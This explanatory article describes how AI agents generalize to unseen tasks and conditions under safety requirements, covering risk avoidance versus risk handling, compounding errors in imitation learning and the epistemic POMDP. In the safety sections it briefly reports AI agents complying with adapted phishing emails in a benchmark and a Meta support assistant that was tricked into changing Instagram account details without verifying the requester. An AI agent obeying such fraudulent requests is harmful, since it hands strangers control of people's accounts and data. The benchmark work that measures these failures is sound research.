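# How AI agents generalize to unseen conditions and unseen tasks under safety requirements

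## Tasks, conditions and safety requirements

An AI agent is a system that chooses a sequence of actions, which affect what it observes later. Examples include a warehouse robot and a language model that operates a company's software. Developers can train an agent on only a limited range of situations, so after deployment it will meet new ones, such as a floor more slippery than any in training or a kind of request it has never handled. Generalization means performing well in those new situations. Many agents must also meet safety requirements, such as keeping out of certain places, in both familiar and new situations.

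### Prediction and action

The usual notion of generalization comes from prediction, where the system answers but does not act. For example, a program might predict from a photograph whether a parcel is damaged. Its developers collect labelled photographs, train the program on most of them and hold back the rest to test it. They normally assume that both sets come from the same source. If the program mislabels 2% of the training photographs and 5% of the test photographs, its generalization gap is three percentage points.

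A small gap can be misleading. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that a program guessing at random does equally badly on both sets, so its gap is zero. The gap also shrinks if the test photographs happen to be easier. They recommend reporting the gap only alongside test performance.

A delivery drone's actions affect the situations it faces next, whereas the program's label for one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. Describing the drone's task therefore takes more terms. The state is a full description of the drone and its surroundings at one moment, including the drone's position, tilt and speed and the movement of the air. An observation is what the sensors pick up of that state, usually only part of it. An action is a setting of the rotors. The transition function gives the next state, or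 the probability of each possible next state, from the current state and the action. At every step the drone also receives a reward, a number the designers define to be higher when the drone is doing its job better, such as minus the squared distance to the delivery address.

The policy is the rule the drone uses to choose an action based on what it has observed and the address it has been given. It is usually a neural network. Each flight produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The horizon is the number of steps in the flight.

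A Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice, consists of states, actions, a transition function, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the agent sees observations instead of the states themselves, the process is partially observable. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

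The same model fits agents that act only through software. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a set of customer-service jobs for language-model agents, formulates each job as a partially observable Markov decision process. The hidden state includes the company's records and the customer's private instructions. The agent sees the conversation and whatever its software tools return, and it acts by calling a tool or sending a message. The customer's next message depends on what the agent wrote before, much as the drone's next position depends on its last thrust. In both cases, an early mistake can lead to states that training barely covered, and errors can accumulate over a run.

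### Task and condition

The drone's task is what someone tells it to achieve on this flight, which is to reach the target address. The steady wind that day is a condition, a feature of the world that the drone does not choose and that stays fixed during the flight. Gusts come and go within a flight, so they are disturbances rather than conditions.

Kirk and colleagues represent tasks and conditions with a single variable, the context. A contextual Markov decision process is a family of processes, one for each context, and the context never changes during a run. Developers train an agent on some contexts and test it on others "zero-shot", meaning without further training. For a self-driving car, the context includes the destination, which determines the reward. It also includes the weather and light, which affect what the cameras show, and the road surface, which affects how the car responds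 to its controls.

It helps to distinguish tasks from conditions because an agent usually gets a description of a new task but may not be told about a new condition. For example, a self-driving car has to be told its destination, but it may have to infer the road surface from how the car handles.

A formal version for tasks comes from Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* Let $\Theta$ be the set of all tasks and $\theta$ one of them. At step $t$ the agent takes the action

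$$u_t = \pi_\phi(o_t, \text{past observations}, \text{past actions}; \theta),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $o_t$ the current observation and $\phi$ the parameters that training adjusts. Because $\theta$ appears inside the policy, this is a task-conditioned policy: one network serves every address. Its performance on a task is the expected total reward, $\mathcal{R}(\phi;\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]$, where the reward $r_t$ depends on $\theta$. Developers train on a subset $\Theta_{\text{train}}$, and the unseen tasks are all the others, $\Theta_{\text{test}} = \Theta \setminus \Theta_{\text{train}}$.

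In one experiment by Slutzky and colleagues, similar to the delivery drone example, a simulated quadcopter flies to target positions on a grid. A network learns to fly to 30 of the positions by imitating a teacher that already flies well, and is then tested on 10 it has never flown to. They measure generalization by how much the network's actions differ from the teacher's on the unseen targets. They don't compare rewards because a safety requirement can lower the best reward available, which would make a perfectly safe drone look like a poor one. They use this set-up to test whether safe behaviour transfers less well than competence.

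Only the task varies in this formulation. To vary the wind as well, we can use the context variable from Kirk and colleagues. We write $c$ for the condition, let the transition function depend on $c$, and divide the conditions into seen and unseen, as we did the tasks.

### Two kinds of safety requirement

A safety requirement is a demand on an agent's behaviour that applies whatever its task is. The drone must stay out of a no-fly zone around a hospital and survive gusts. These two requirements correspond to the two notions of safety that Slutzky and colleagues define.

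In risk avoidance, the agent is given a set of banned states, $\mathcal{X}_{\text{ban}}$, and must choose its actions so that its state $x_t$ satisfies $x_t \notin \mathcal{X}_{\text{ban}}$ at every step $t$. Even a single step inside the set is a violation. In the quadcopter experiment, the banned states are those inside 25 cubes, which are placed at random but leave every target reachable.

Risk handling starts from a set of altered transition functions, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{dist}}$, each describing a possible disturbance to the environment. The agent must act so that replacing the normal transition function with any member of this set does not significantly reduce $\mathcal{R}(\phi;\theta)$. For the quadcopter, the set contains every pattern of pushes no stronger than 20% of its weight over a two-second flight of 100 steps. The quadcopter cannot prevent these pushes, so it has to fly well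 despite them.

So risk avoidance is a yes-or-no test on states, and the test is the same for every address. Risk handling depends on the reward and therefore on the task, and somebody has to decide how large a reduction counts as significant. In the simplest case they study, Slutzky and colleagues need no such threshold, because the agent has to maximize its reward under the worst disturbance in the set. (Reinforcement learning often softens risk avoidance too, by limiting the expected total cost of violations instead of forbidding each one.)

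The two can also interact. A drone that flies along the edge of the no-fly zone meets the first requirement in still air, but a gust can push it into the zone. Staying out of the zone under every disturbance in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{dist}}$ is a stronger requirement than either definition alone. The quadcopter experiments test the cubes and the pushes separately.

A harder case for the distinction is a customer-service agent that receives a phishing message, a fraudulent request made to look genuine. Slutzky and colleagues class phishing as risk handling, along with wind gusts and slippery roads. That fits the arrival of the message, which the agent does not control. It fits a leak of customer data to a stranger less well, because the leak depends on what the agent does, and a designer could ban the state in which a stranger holds the data.

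The fraudster's message is best read as triggering two requirements. The agent must keep serving real customers even though some of its mail is hostile (risk handling), and it must never release the data (risk avoidance). The second requirement is essential because, if the reward counts only answered requests, an agent that complies with the fraudster loses no reward and passes the risk-handling test while leaking the data.

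Results from email agents support using more than one test. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) measures how often an agent sets a phishing email aside and, separately, how often it complies with the request. A third score also covers harmless mail and falls when the agent treats it as phishing. In the first experiment, all six agents caught every phishing email from older public collections and complied with none. When the emails were adapted to each agent, four of the six missed many; two of those four often complied, and the other two complied less often. An agent can evidently fail to recognize an attack and still not do the harm, at least in a test that scored the actions it chose and the replies it drafted without carrying them out.

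Even when the banned states are "known to the agent", it may not know whether it is about to enter one. In May 2026 attackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of prominent Instagram accounts, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that the assistant changed account details without verifying who was asking; Meta says it has fixed the flaw. A drone with a working position sensor can tell which side of the boundary it is on, but a support assistant has to check who is asking, because the same change is routine when the owner requests it and forbidden when a stranger does.

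### Four combinations

With conditions and tasks each either seen or unseen, an agent can face four kinds of test. For the drone they look like this:

| Wind | Address | What success means | What safety means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Seen | It delivers again, on a flight that differs in detail from the practice flights | It stays out of the zone and copes with gusts on a familiar route |
| Unseen | Seen | It delivers although the same thrust now moves it differently | It stays out although the wind pushes it off its usual line, and it keeps enough thrust in reserve for gusts |
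| Seen | Unseen | It finds its way to a place it has never flown to | It works out where the zone lies on a new route, and copes with gusts there |
| Unseen | Unseen | It finds a new place in unfamiliar air | It does both of these at once, with no practised route to fall back on |

The zone and the permitted range of gusts are the same in all four rows, but the behaviour needed to satisfy these requirements changes. Suppose the zone lay to the left of every practice route. A drone that had only learned to keep right would never enter the zone in training, but it would fly into it on its first trip to an address on the other side.

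Even the first row involves some generalization, since no two flights are identical. Slutzky and colleagues check for it by holding back one in six flights to each training target, with a slightly different starting point. They warn that safety on new flights to old targets does not imply safety on flights to new targets. Good results in the second and third rows also don't guarantee good results in the fourth. For example, a crosswind that is harmless on every practised route may be dangerous on a new route along the edge of the zone.

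Insulin dosing is a clear example of the second row. The controller has the same task for every patient, but each patient's physiology is a condition it cannot choose. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use diabetes as their test case for this reason. They observe that earlier work on changed conditions mostly measured reward and largely did not examine whether safety constraints still held.

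### Why success and safety need separate scores

If the drone has to deliver a parcel to a new address directly behind the hospital, it flies straight through the no-fly zone and sets the parcel down at the right door. It has completed the task but broken a safety requirement. Greater skill at the task would not have prevented this. In the quadcopter experiment, the reward is minus the squared distance to the target, with no term for the cubes, so a straight path through a cube gets a higher reward than a detour around it.

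A drone that never takes off has the opposite problem. It enters no banned state, and its reward is equally low in any weather, so it technically meets the general definition of handling risk too. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), a study of language-model agents, guards against this by building each task in two versions that differ in a single fact, such as whether approval has been given. It records violations and safe completions in the risky version, and successes in the harmless one. An agent that refuses every task therefore gets a perfect violation score but no successes.

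An agent can obey every prohibition and still fail to do its job, and refusing is only one way this happens. Banerjee and colleagues ran sixteen systems on 165 customer-service jobs that carried explicit prohibitions. The systems broke no prohibitions in 91.2% of the 2,640 trials, but they both obeyed the prohibitions and met every other requirement in only 66.8%. The researchers count a job as done only if every check passes, so a trial with a forbidden step fails even if the final record is correct.

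*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit, so restoring a safe state later does not erase an earlier violation. Two of the twelve models tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7 Max, had nearly equal scores on the combined measure of safe success, at 59.4% and 58.9% of runs, but Gemini kept every safety constraint in 99.5% of its runs and Qwen in 90.4%.

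Agents in the cockpit rarely reached the goal by breaking a safety rule, as the drone did. This happened in 20 of 2,628 runs. Of the 296 runs with a violation, 276 also left the procedure unfinished, so poor safety and poor performance mostly went together. The setting may partly explain this. Aircraft handbooks generally forbid actions that make an emergency worse, whereas the drone can deliver its parcel sooner by crossing the no-fly zone, which lies across its shortest route.

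## How an agent's errors change what it meets next

Suppose a human pilot flies the delivery drone along a route many times, and a network learns to reproduce the pilot's actions from the recorded sensor readings. This is imitation learning. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the network just fits the recorded pairs of observation and action. When the drone then flies the same route by itself in the same wind, its own small mistakes will still take it into situations that are missing from the recordings.

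*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) uses a video-game car to illustrate the problem. A person drives down the middle of the road, so nearly all the training images show the view from there. When the learned controller makes a small steering error, the car drifts toward the road's edge. Images of the edge were rare in training, so the controller is more likely to err again, and the car often ends up off the road. The car failed three or four times per lap, and the usual explanations for poor learning don't fit. A simple linear predictor was adequate for the steering task, the generalization gap was small, and a very large training set did not help.

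### Why the cost can grow with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let $T$ be the horizon, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Suppose the learner chooses a different action from the expert with average probability $\epsilon$, measured in the states that the expert visits. A predictor with that error rate would make $T\epsilon$ mistakes in $T$ answers. For an imitator, the guarantee is only

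$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, $\pi^*$ the expert's policy and $\hat\pi$ the learner's.

The argument is short. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in states that the demonstrations cover. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$, the learner's error rate at that step in the expert's states. After the mistake the learner could be anywhere, so the worst case is a cost of 1 on that step and every later one, which makes $T-t+1$ steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

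$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ counts the opportunities for a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that the mistake can spoil.

For example, an agent that errs with probability 0.001 per step and never recovers is off course at step $t$ with probability $1-0.999^t$. Over 100 steps, it spends an average of about 4.9 steps off course, compared with 0.1 if each error affected only its own step. Doubling the number of steps to 200 raises the average to 18.8, nearly four times as much.

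The errors behind these averages are distributed very unevenly across runs. About 90% of the 100-step runs contain no error, while in the rest the agent spends about half the run off course. A developer who watched 20 test flights would have roughly a one-in-seven chance of seeing no errors.

An agent that never recovers is the extreme case. Bagnell suggests reading $T$ as an effective horizon, meaning how long one mistake can keep causing others. If the agent above got back on course within ten steps, it would be off course for only about one step per run.

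### Demonstrations in the states the learner reaches

If the trouble is that the expert never visits the learner's states, one remedy is to collect the expert's advice there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it works as follows:

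1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner runs its current policy. In every state it reaches, the expert states which action would have been right. The algorithm records this action but does not carry it out.
3. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and the learner trains again on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the developer keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

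When the learner drifts towards the edge of the road, the next round of training includes how the expert would steer back. Bagnell reports that in the driving game, DAgger quickly reduced failures to nearly zero per lap with the same number of examples from the expert.

The guarantee depends on $u$, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues compare the learner with a series of hybrid policies, each of which hands control to the expert one step earlier than the last. Letting the learner act for one more step adds at most $u$ times its error rate in the states it reaches itself. The extra cost over a run of $T$ steps is therefore at most $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in those states. With enough rounds, DAgger finds a policy that comes close to this bound.

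If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the accumulated loss grows only linearly with the horizon $T$. If a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the loss can again grow quadratically. DAgger can make steps inside the no-fly zone rarer, but for risk avoidance those steps still count, even if the expert can fly back out. DAgger also has to let a partly trained policy make mistakes, which is easier to allow in a video game than in flight over a hospital.

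### Actions from a fixed list

Foster, Block and Misra replied in 2024 that the quadratic penalty is not inherent in behaviour cloning. They considered training with log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the learner gave the expert's action. Summed over a run, log-loss measures how probable the expert's whole sequence of actions is under the learner's policy, so minimizing it fits the policy to entire runs.

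Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the learner can represent, let $n$ be the number of demonstrations, and assume that the expert's policy belongs to $\Pi$. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, the result implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the demonstrations,

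$$P(\text{the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run}) \;\le\; \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The horizon $T$ does not appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is about 0.4%, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. This is consistent with the older bound, which holds the error rate per step fixed. Here, the guaranteed error rate per step falls as the horizon grows, because longer demonstrations contain more examples. One departure can still spoil up to $T$ steps, so the possible loss grows linearly with $T$.

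The assumption that $\Pi$ contains the expert fails when a small model imitates a large one, or when the expert relies on memory and the learner sees only the current observation. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the penalty then returns. Any training objective that adds up a loss step by step can produce a policy that is worse than the best one in $\Pi$ by a factor that grows in proportion to the horizon. A different estimator avoids this in principle, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

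Language models choose each token from a fixed vocabulary, so their actions are discrete, but they still show a form of compounding error. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long sequences of simple steps and found that they made more errors once their own earlier errors were in the context. Removing older turns from the context helped, but this works only for tasks that don't depend on those turns. Prompting the models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarizes those results, the effect did not depend on model size, but it disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. So language models can avoid this compounding, at least on simple tasks.

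### Continuous actions in a stable system

The log-loss argument applies only if the learner can match the expert exactly most of the time. A drone's rotor settings vary continuously, so an exact match is practically impossible. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, illustrate this with a learner that estimates a curve of limited steepness from $n$ noiseless samples. The learner can get within about $1/n$ of the curve, but its chance of predicting the exact value at a new point can still be zero. Every action is then slightly wrong, and the agent's performance depends on whether these small errors stay small.

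In this setting, the state $x_t$ and the action $u_t$ are lists of real numbers, and the next state is $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)$, with no randomness. The learner gets $n$ expert demonstrations of length $T$. It does not know $f$, and it cannot practise or ask the expert for more information. It then acts in the same system, with the same task and the same distribution of starting states as in the demonstrations.

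Simchowitz and colleagues also make the system as benign as they can, by assuming exponential stability. Take two runs of the system with different starting states and different actions. There must be constants $C\ge 1$ and $0<\rho<1$ such that

$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \;\le\; C\rho^{t}\|x_1-x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|.$$

The assumption is that the effect of any past difference shrinks by a constant factor per step, both for the system on its own and for the system under the expert's control. With a factor of $\rho=0.9$, for instance, the bound on the effect of a single push falls to about a tenth of its initial value after 22 steps.

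It seems that errors should die out under these conditions, but they can explode. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of such systems in which an algorithm can bring the error in the expert's states down to a small value $\epsilon_n$, which shrinks as demonstrations are added. Yet for any algorithm that returns a smooth, deterministic policy, some system in the family makes the error in execution at least proportional to

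$$\min\{1.05^{T}\epsilon_n,\; 1/(ML^2)\}.$$

Here $L$ is the policy's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that caused it, and $M$ limits how sharply the policy can bend. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. Adding random noise that is the same in every state does not help. Using the same recordings more cleverly, as in offline reinforcement learning, does not help either, because the result restricts the policy but not the training method.

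### Two systems the learner cannot tell apart

The proof rests on a pair of systems that produce identical demonstrations but need opposite corrections. In a version with concrete numbers, the state has two coordinates, $p$ and $q$, and the action has two parts, $u$ and $v$. The next values are:

| | Next $p$ | Next $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| System A | $1.5p + 0.75q + u$ | $-0.75p + v$ |
| System B | $-0.875p + 0.75q + u$ | $v$ |

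Without control, both systems settle to zero. Each system has an expert that brings the state to zero in one step. The expert for A uses $u=-1.5p-0.75q$ and $v=0.75p$, and the expert for B uses $u=0.875p-0.75q$ and $v=0$.

If $p=0$ in every demonstration, both experts use $u=-0.75q$ and $v=0$, and their recordings look the same. A learner that matches them has the policy $u=ap-0.75q$ near zero, where the data don't determine $a$. (Any smooth policy is approximately linear near zero, which is why the theorem needs smoothness.) Under this policy, each step multiplies $p$ by $1.5+a$ in system A and by $a-0.875$ in system B. For $p$ to shrink, $a$ must be between $-2.5$ and $-0.5$ in A and between $-0.125$ and $1.875$ in B, so no single value of $a$ works in both systems.

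The best compromise is $a=-0.3125$, but $p$ still grows by almost 19% per step in either system. After 40 steps, an initial error of one millimetre grows to nearly a metre.

System A was stable without any action because $q$ limited $p$ through the term $0.75q$. The expert's action cancels that term and replaces it with a better correction, $-1.5p$. The learner copies the cancellation but not the correction, which never appears in the demonstrations. Taking no action would have kept the system stable, but it would have failed to match the expert whenever $q$ was nonzero.

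In the full proof, the first error in $p$ arises in a separate region where half the runs start. The expert's first action there lands exactly on $p=0$, but it follows a curve that the learner can only approximate, so the learner lands slightly to one side.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a system of this kind. As behaviour cloning progressed, the error on held-out demonstrations fell while the error in execution rose, so a developer who looked only at the held-out error would have kept training. Over long runs, random actions did better than every learned policy because the system damped them.

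### Ways to stop the growth

The theorem covers smooth policies that react only to the current state and whose noise, if any, is the same in every state, so relaxing any of these restrictions might help. In the example above, a policy could alternate between $a=-1.5$ and $a=0.875$. One of these values cancels $p$ immediately, and the other multiplies it by 2.375, but only once.

Robotics has a more practical method, action chunking, in which the policy predicts a series of actions from one observation and carries out several before observing again. In a stable system, errors partly fade during each chunk, before the policy can react to them and make them worse. Simchowitz and colleagues saw no exponential growth in error with chunking in their simulations. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues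 (2025) then proved that sufficiently long chunks keep the error in execution within a constant multiple of the error on demonstrations, whatever the horizon. The chunks can be fairly short, but the system has to be stable without the learned policy. Robot arms often meet this condition because a fast low-level controller tracks the positions that the policy outputs.

How chunking helps on real tasks is less settled. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared it with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, an ordinary policy succeeded in 68.9% of runs, a chunked one in 89.2% and a delayed one in 94.0%. They argue that older observations help because fewer errors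 had accumulated by then, so the observations look more like the demonstrations.

Delay did not always work as well as chunking, however. On a harder task, hanging a tool on a frame, the ordinary policy succeeded 28.0% of the time, the delayed one 51.6% and the chunked one 75.2%. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the difference to the way chunking combines predictions based on observations of different ages. Some of the benefit is also unrelated to compounding. For example, people pause before pulling a drawer open, and a policy that receives only the current observation has no record of how long it has already waited.

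Diffusion policies, another option, produce an action by starting from random noise and refining it in stages, so the amount and shape of the randomness can differ from state to state. They beat plain behaviour cloning in the simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, but there is no matching guarantee. A theorem in the same paper shows that errors still compound somewhat under a broad class of smooth random policies, though large errors become rare.

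The third solution is better data. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that even plain behaviour cloning avoids the exponential factor if the expert's states are spread out in every direction around the usual path. In the example, a few demonstrations with $p\neq 0$ would have revealed the right value of $a$. A very precise expert may never provide such demonstrations, because its recordings contain no deviations to correct.

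### Unstable systems

A quadcopter tips over without feedback control, so at the level of rotor thrusts it is not stable on its own. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for systems like this, even when the expert keeps the system stable, the error in execution over $T$ steps can be at least proportional to $2^T\epsilon_n$, until it reaches a fixed ceiling. The factor $2^T$ exceeds a million at 20 steps. The result applies to every learning algorithm and every kind of policy, including randomized policies and policies with memory, so neither chunking nor diffusion can help in the worst case. It requires a state with enough dimensions, at least 43 for a run of 100 steps.

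When the system is unstable, learning from the expert's ordinary demonstrations alone therefore cannot, in general, keep errors from compounding, and the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues add small random pushes to the expert's actions in some of the runs and record the action that the expert intended. The pushes move the system off the usual path in the directions where errors would grow, so the recordings show how the expert corrects them. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for smooth systems that the expert keeps stable, this prevents exponential compounding with a single round of data collection, whereas DAgger needs the expert to return repeatedly. On a simulated running robot, the method with enough noise worked about as well as methods that collect data from the expert repeatedly.

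## Unseen conditions

A drone trained by imitation can go off course even in the wind it trained in, because its mistakes take it into states it didn't see in training. Flying to a familiar address in a new wind adds a second difficulty, because the same thrust now moves the drone differently and the drone may have no sensor that measures the wind.

### New values, new combinations and values out of range

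In a contextual Markov decision process, each run begins with a random draw of the condition $c$ and of a starting state. The next state $x_{t+1}$ and the reward $r_t$ then depend on $c$ as well as on the current state $x_t$ and the action $u_t$:

$$x_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid x_t,u_t,c),\qquad r_t=r(x_t,u_t,c),$$

A policy's score is its expected total reward over the unseen conditions. Kirk and colleagues let the policy use everything it has observed since the start of the run, so the drone may adjust to the wind in flight, but it gets no practice flights in that wind.

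One survey uses friction and gravity to illustrate three kinds of new condition. In some training runs, friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and in the others, gravity varies over the same range while friction stays at 1. As a safety example, suppose the agent is a wheeled robot that has to brake before an obstacle. From a given speed, its stopping distance is inversely proportional to the product of friction and gravity.

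| Friction | Gravity | Kind of test | Stopping distance (normal = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | Interpolation: inside the training range | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Combinatorial interpolation: familiar values in a new combination | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Extrapolation: friction is out of range | 10 |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | Extrapolation: both are out of range | 0.6 |

In training, the robot never needs more than twice the normal stopping distance. If it learns to leave only that much room, it will hit the obstacle in the second test, even though both values appeared in training. It stops easily in the last test, despite two values that did not appear in training. The danger depends on how the factors combine, and the kind of novelty predicts it only roughly.

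Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along an ordered scale, such as friction, to be the easiest kind of test and extrapolation to an unseen category, such as a new type of floor, to be the hardest. They see no reason for a standard reinforcement-learning policy to act correctly on values entirely outside its training. More data of the same kind would not help. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that even an agent with infinite data and computation would only learn to solve the training task.

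Developers therefore try to widen the training range. Domain randomization varies friction, lighting and other factors in a simulator, in the hope that the real world falls inside the range, but learning slows as the range grows. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) instead estimates how the dynamics and rewards respond to a small change in the condition, and uses this to generate training data for neighbouring conditions. This improved generalization in environments that change smoothly with the condition, unlike a wet road, which changes abruptly when it freezes at 0°C.

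Another option is to tell the agent which condition it is in. If the correct action is "left" in one condition and "right" in another, and the agent's observations are otherwise the same, no policy without that information can be correct in both. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that using a second network to modify the policy gave better results outside the training range than adding the condition to the policy's inputs.

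The early benchmarks, CoinRun (2019) and Procgen (2020), could not separate the three kinds of test. Both generated video-game levels from random seeds, and the standard Procgen test trained an agent on 200 levels of a game before testing it on the full range. Agents often did much worse on the new levels. Several research groups raised scores on both old and new levels by altering the training images, such as by adding random distortions. But a seed gives researchers no control over what varies, so they could not tell which kind of novelty had made an agent fail. Kirk and colleagues recommend generating part of each level at random and letting the researcher set the rest.

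### Why the best policy in training can be the wrong one

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that acting creates a problem even when new conditions come from the training range, which is supposed to be the easy case.

In one example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters to feed them. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works in 95% of all zoos, or follow a hand-drawn map that shows where the otters are. With enough practice, it can read every training map correctly, so training for the highest reward produces a robot that follows the map. If this robot reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it fails four times as often in new zoos as a robot that looks through the windows.

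Testing the robot in zoos held back from training would reveal the 80%. It would not by itself produce a robot that looks through windows, because that behaviour earns less reward in every training zoo.

The robot could do better still if it could tell which maps it was likely to misread. Suppose half of the new maps resemble the training maps, and the robot reads all of those correctly and 60% of the others. That also averages 80%. If it followed the familiar-looking maps and looked through the windows in the other zoos, it would succeed in 97.5% of new zoos.

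The map contains everything the robot needs, so the task is fully observed by the usual definition. But the otters' location is partly hidden from a robot that cannot read the map reliably. Ghosh and colleagues call this implicit partial observability. It arises because the number of training zoos is limited, even when the new zoos come from the same distribution.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on a task that is almost ordinary prediction. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to choose its category from ten. A correct guess ends the run. After a wrong guess, the agent loses one point and has to guess again at the same picture, up to 20 times. The researchers trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with deep Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Because the picture stays the same, the trained agent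 repeats its first guess every time, even though that guess was wrong.

Suppose the first guess is wrong for 10% of new pictures. An agent that repeats its wrong guess for 20 steps loses $0.1\times 20 = 2$ points per picture on average. An agent that guesses at random after its first mistake loses about 0.9 points, and one whose second guess is always right loses 0.1. All three would score the same if each run ended after one guess, as in prediction. In the experiment, the trained agent was compared with an agent that guessed at random after a mistake and one that tried the remaining labels in order of probability. It did as well as both on the training pictures but worse than both on new ones.

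Here the loss grows with the horizon even though the agent stays in the same state, because the policy doesn't use the fact that its first guess was wrong. This differs from compounding errors in imitation learning, where each error can take the agent to a new state.

### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues turn this into a general model. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the agent's training experience. Many possible worlds $\mathcal{M}$ are consistent with it, and Bayesian reasoning gives each one a probability, $P(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})$. In the clothing task, each world is a different rule for labelling the pictures. The epistemic POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process in which the hidden part is the identity of the world ("epistemic" means "concerning knowledge"):

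1. Each run starts with a random draw of one world from $P(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})$.
2. The agent acts in that world until the run ends.
3. It observes the ordinary state, but not which world it is in.

A policy's expected total reward in this process is

$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim P(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\right],$$

where $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ is its expected total reward in world $\mathcal{M}$. This equals the expected reward in deployment, provided that the probabilities assigned to the worlds before training were right.

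The best policy generally needs memory, since earlier events in a run are evidence about which world the agent is in. In the clothing task, an agent with memory should try the labels in order of probability and never repeat one. Without memory, the best policy chooses labels at random, each with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being correct. If one label has a 90% chance and another 10%, the agent should choose the more likely label 75% of the time. With no limit on the number of guesses, it makes 0.6 wrong guesses on average, compared with 0.1 for an agent with memory.

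Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a policy can be optimal in nearly every possible world and still be a bad choice. Suppose pressing a switch earns 1 point in 99% of the worlds and loses 200 points in the other 1%. Pressing it at every step is the best policy in 99% of the worlds, but it loses about 1 point per step on average across all of them. Pressing it at random half the time loses half as much, and never pressing it loses nothing.

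In another of their examples, an agent is in one of two equally likely worlds and has two switches. One switch earns 1 point in the first world and loses 2 in the second, and the other does the reverse. An agent without memory does best by pressing neither, although this is not the best action in either world. An agent with memory could press one to find out which world it is in. Experimenting like this is reasonable when a mistake loses 2 points, but not when it puts a drone inside a no-fly zone.

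### LEEP and later methods

Calculating the probability of every possible world is impractical for all but simple problems. Ghosh and colleagues approximate the distribution with a method called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), which trains several policies together, four in their experiments:

1. It draws a random sample of the training levels for each policy, with replacement, so that each one practises on a different selection.
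2. Each policy learns on its own levels through PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.
3. Each policy also incurs a penalty for differing from a combined policy.
4. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, and then rescales these numbers so that they add up to 1.

If all four policies confidently choose "left", so does the combined policy. If two choose "left" and two "right", it picks between them at random. It therefore acts more randomly where the training levels leave more doubt about the best action. Ghosh and colleagues prove that adding the same amount of randomness everywhere can fail badly, because it also spoils decisions the agent already gets right.

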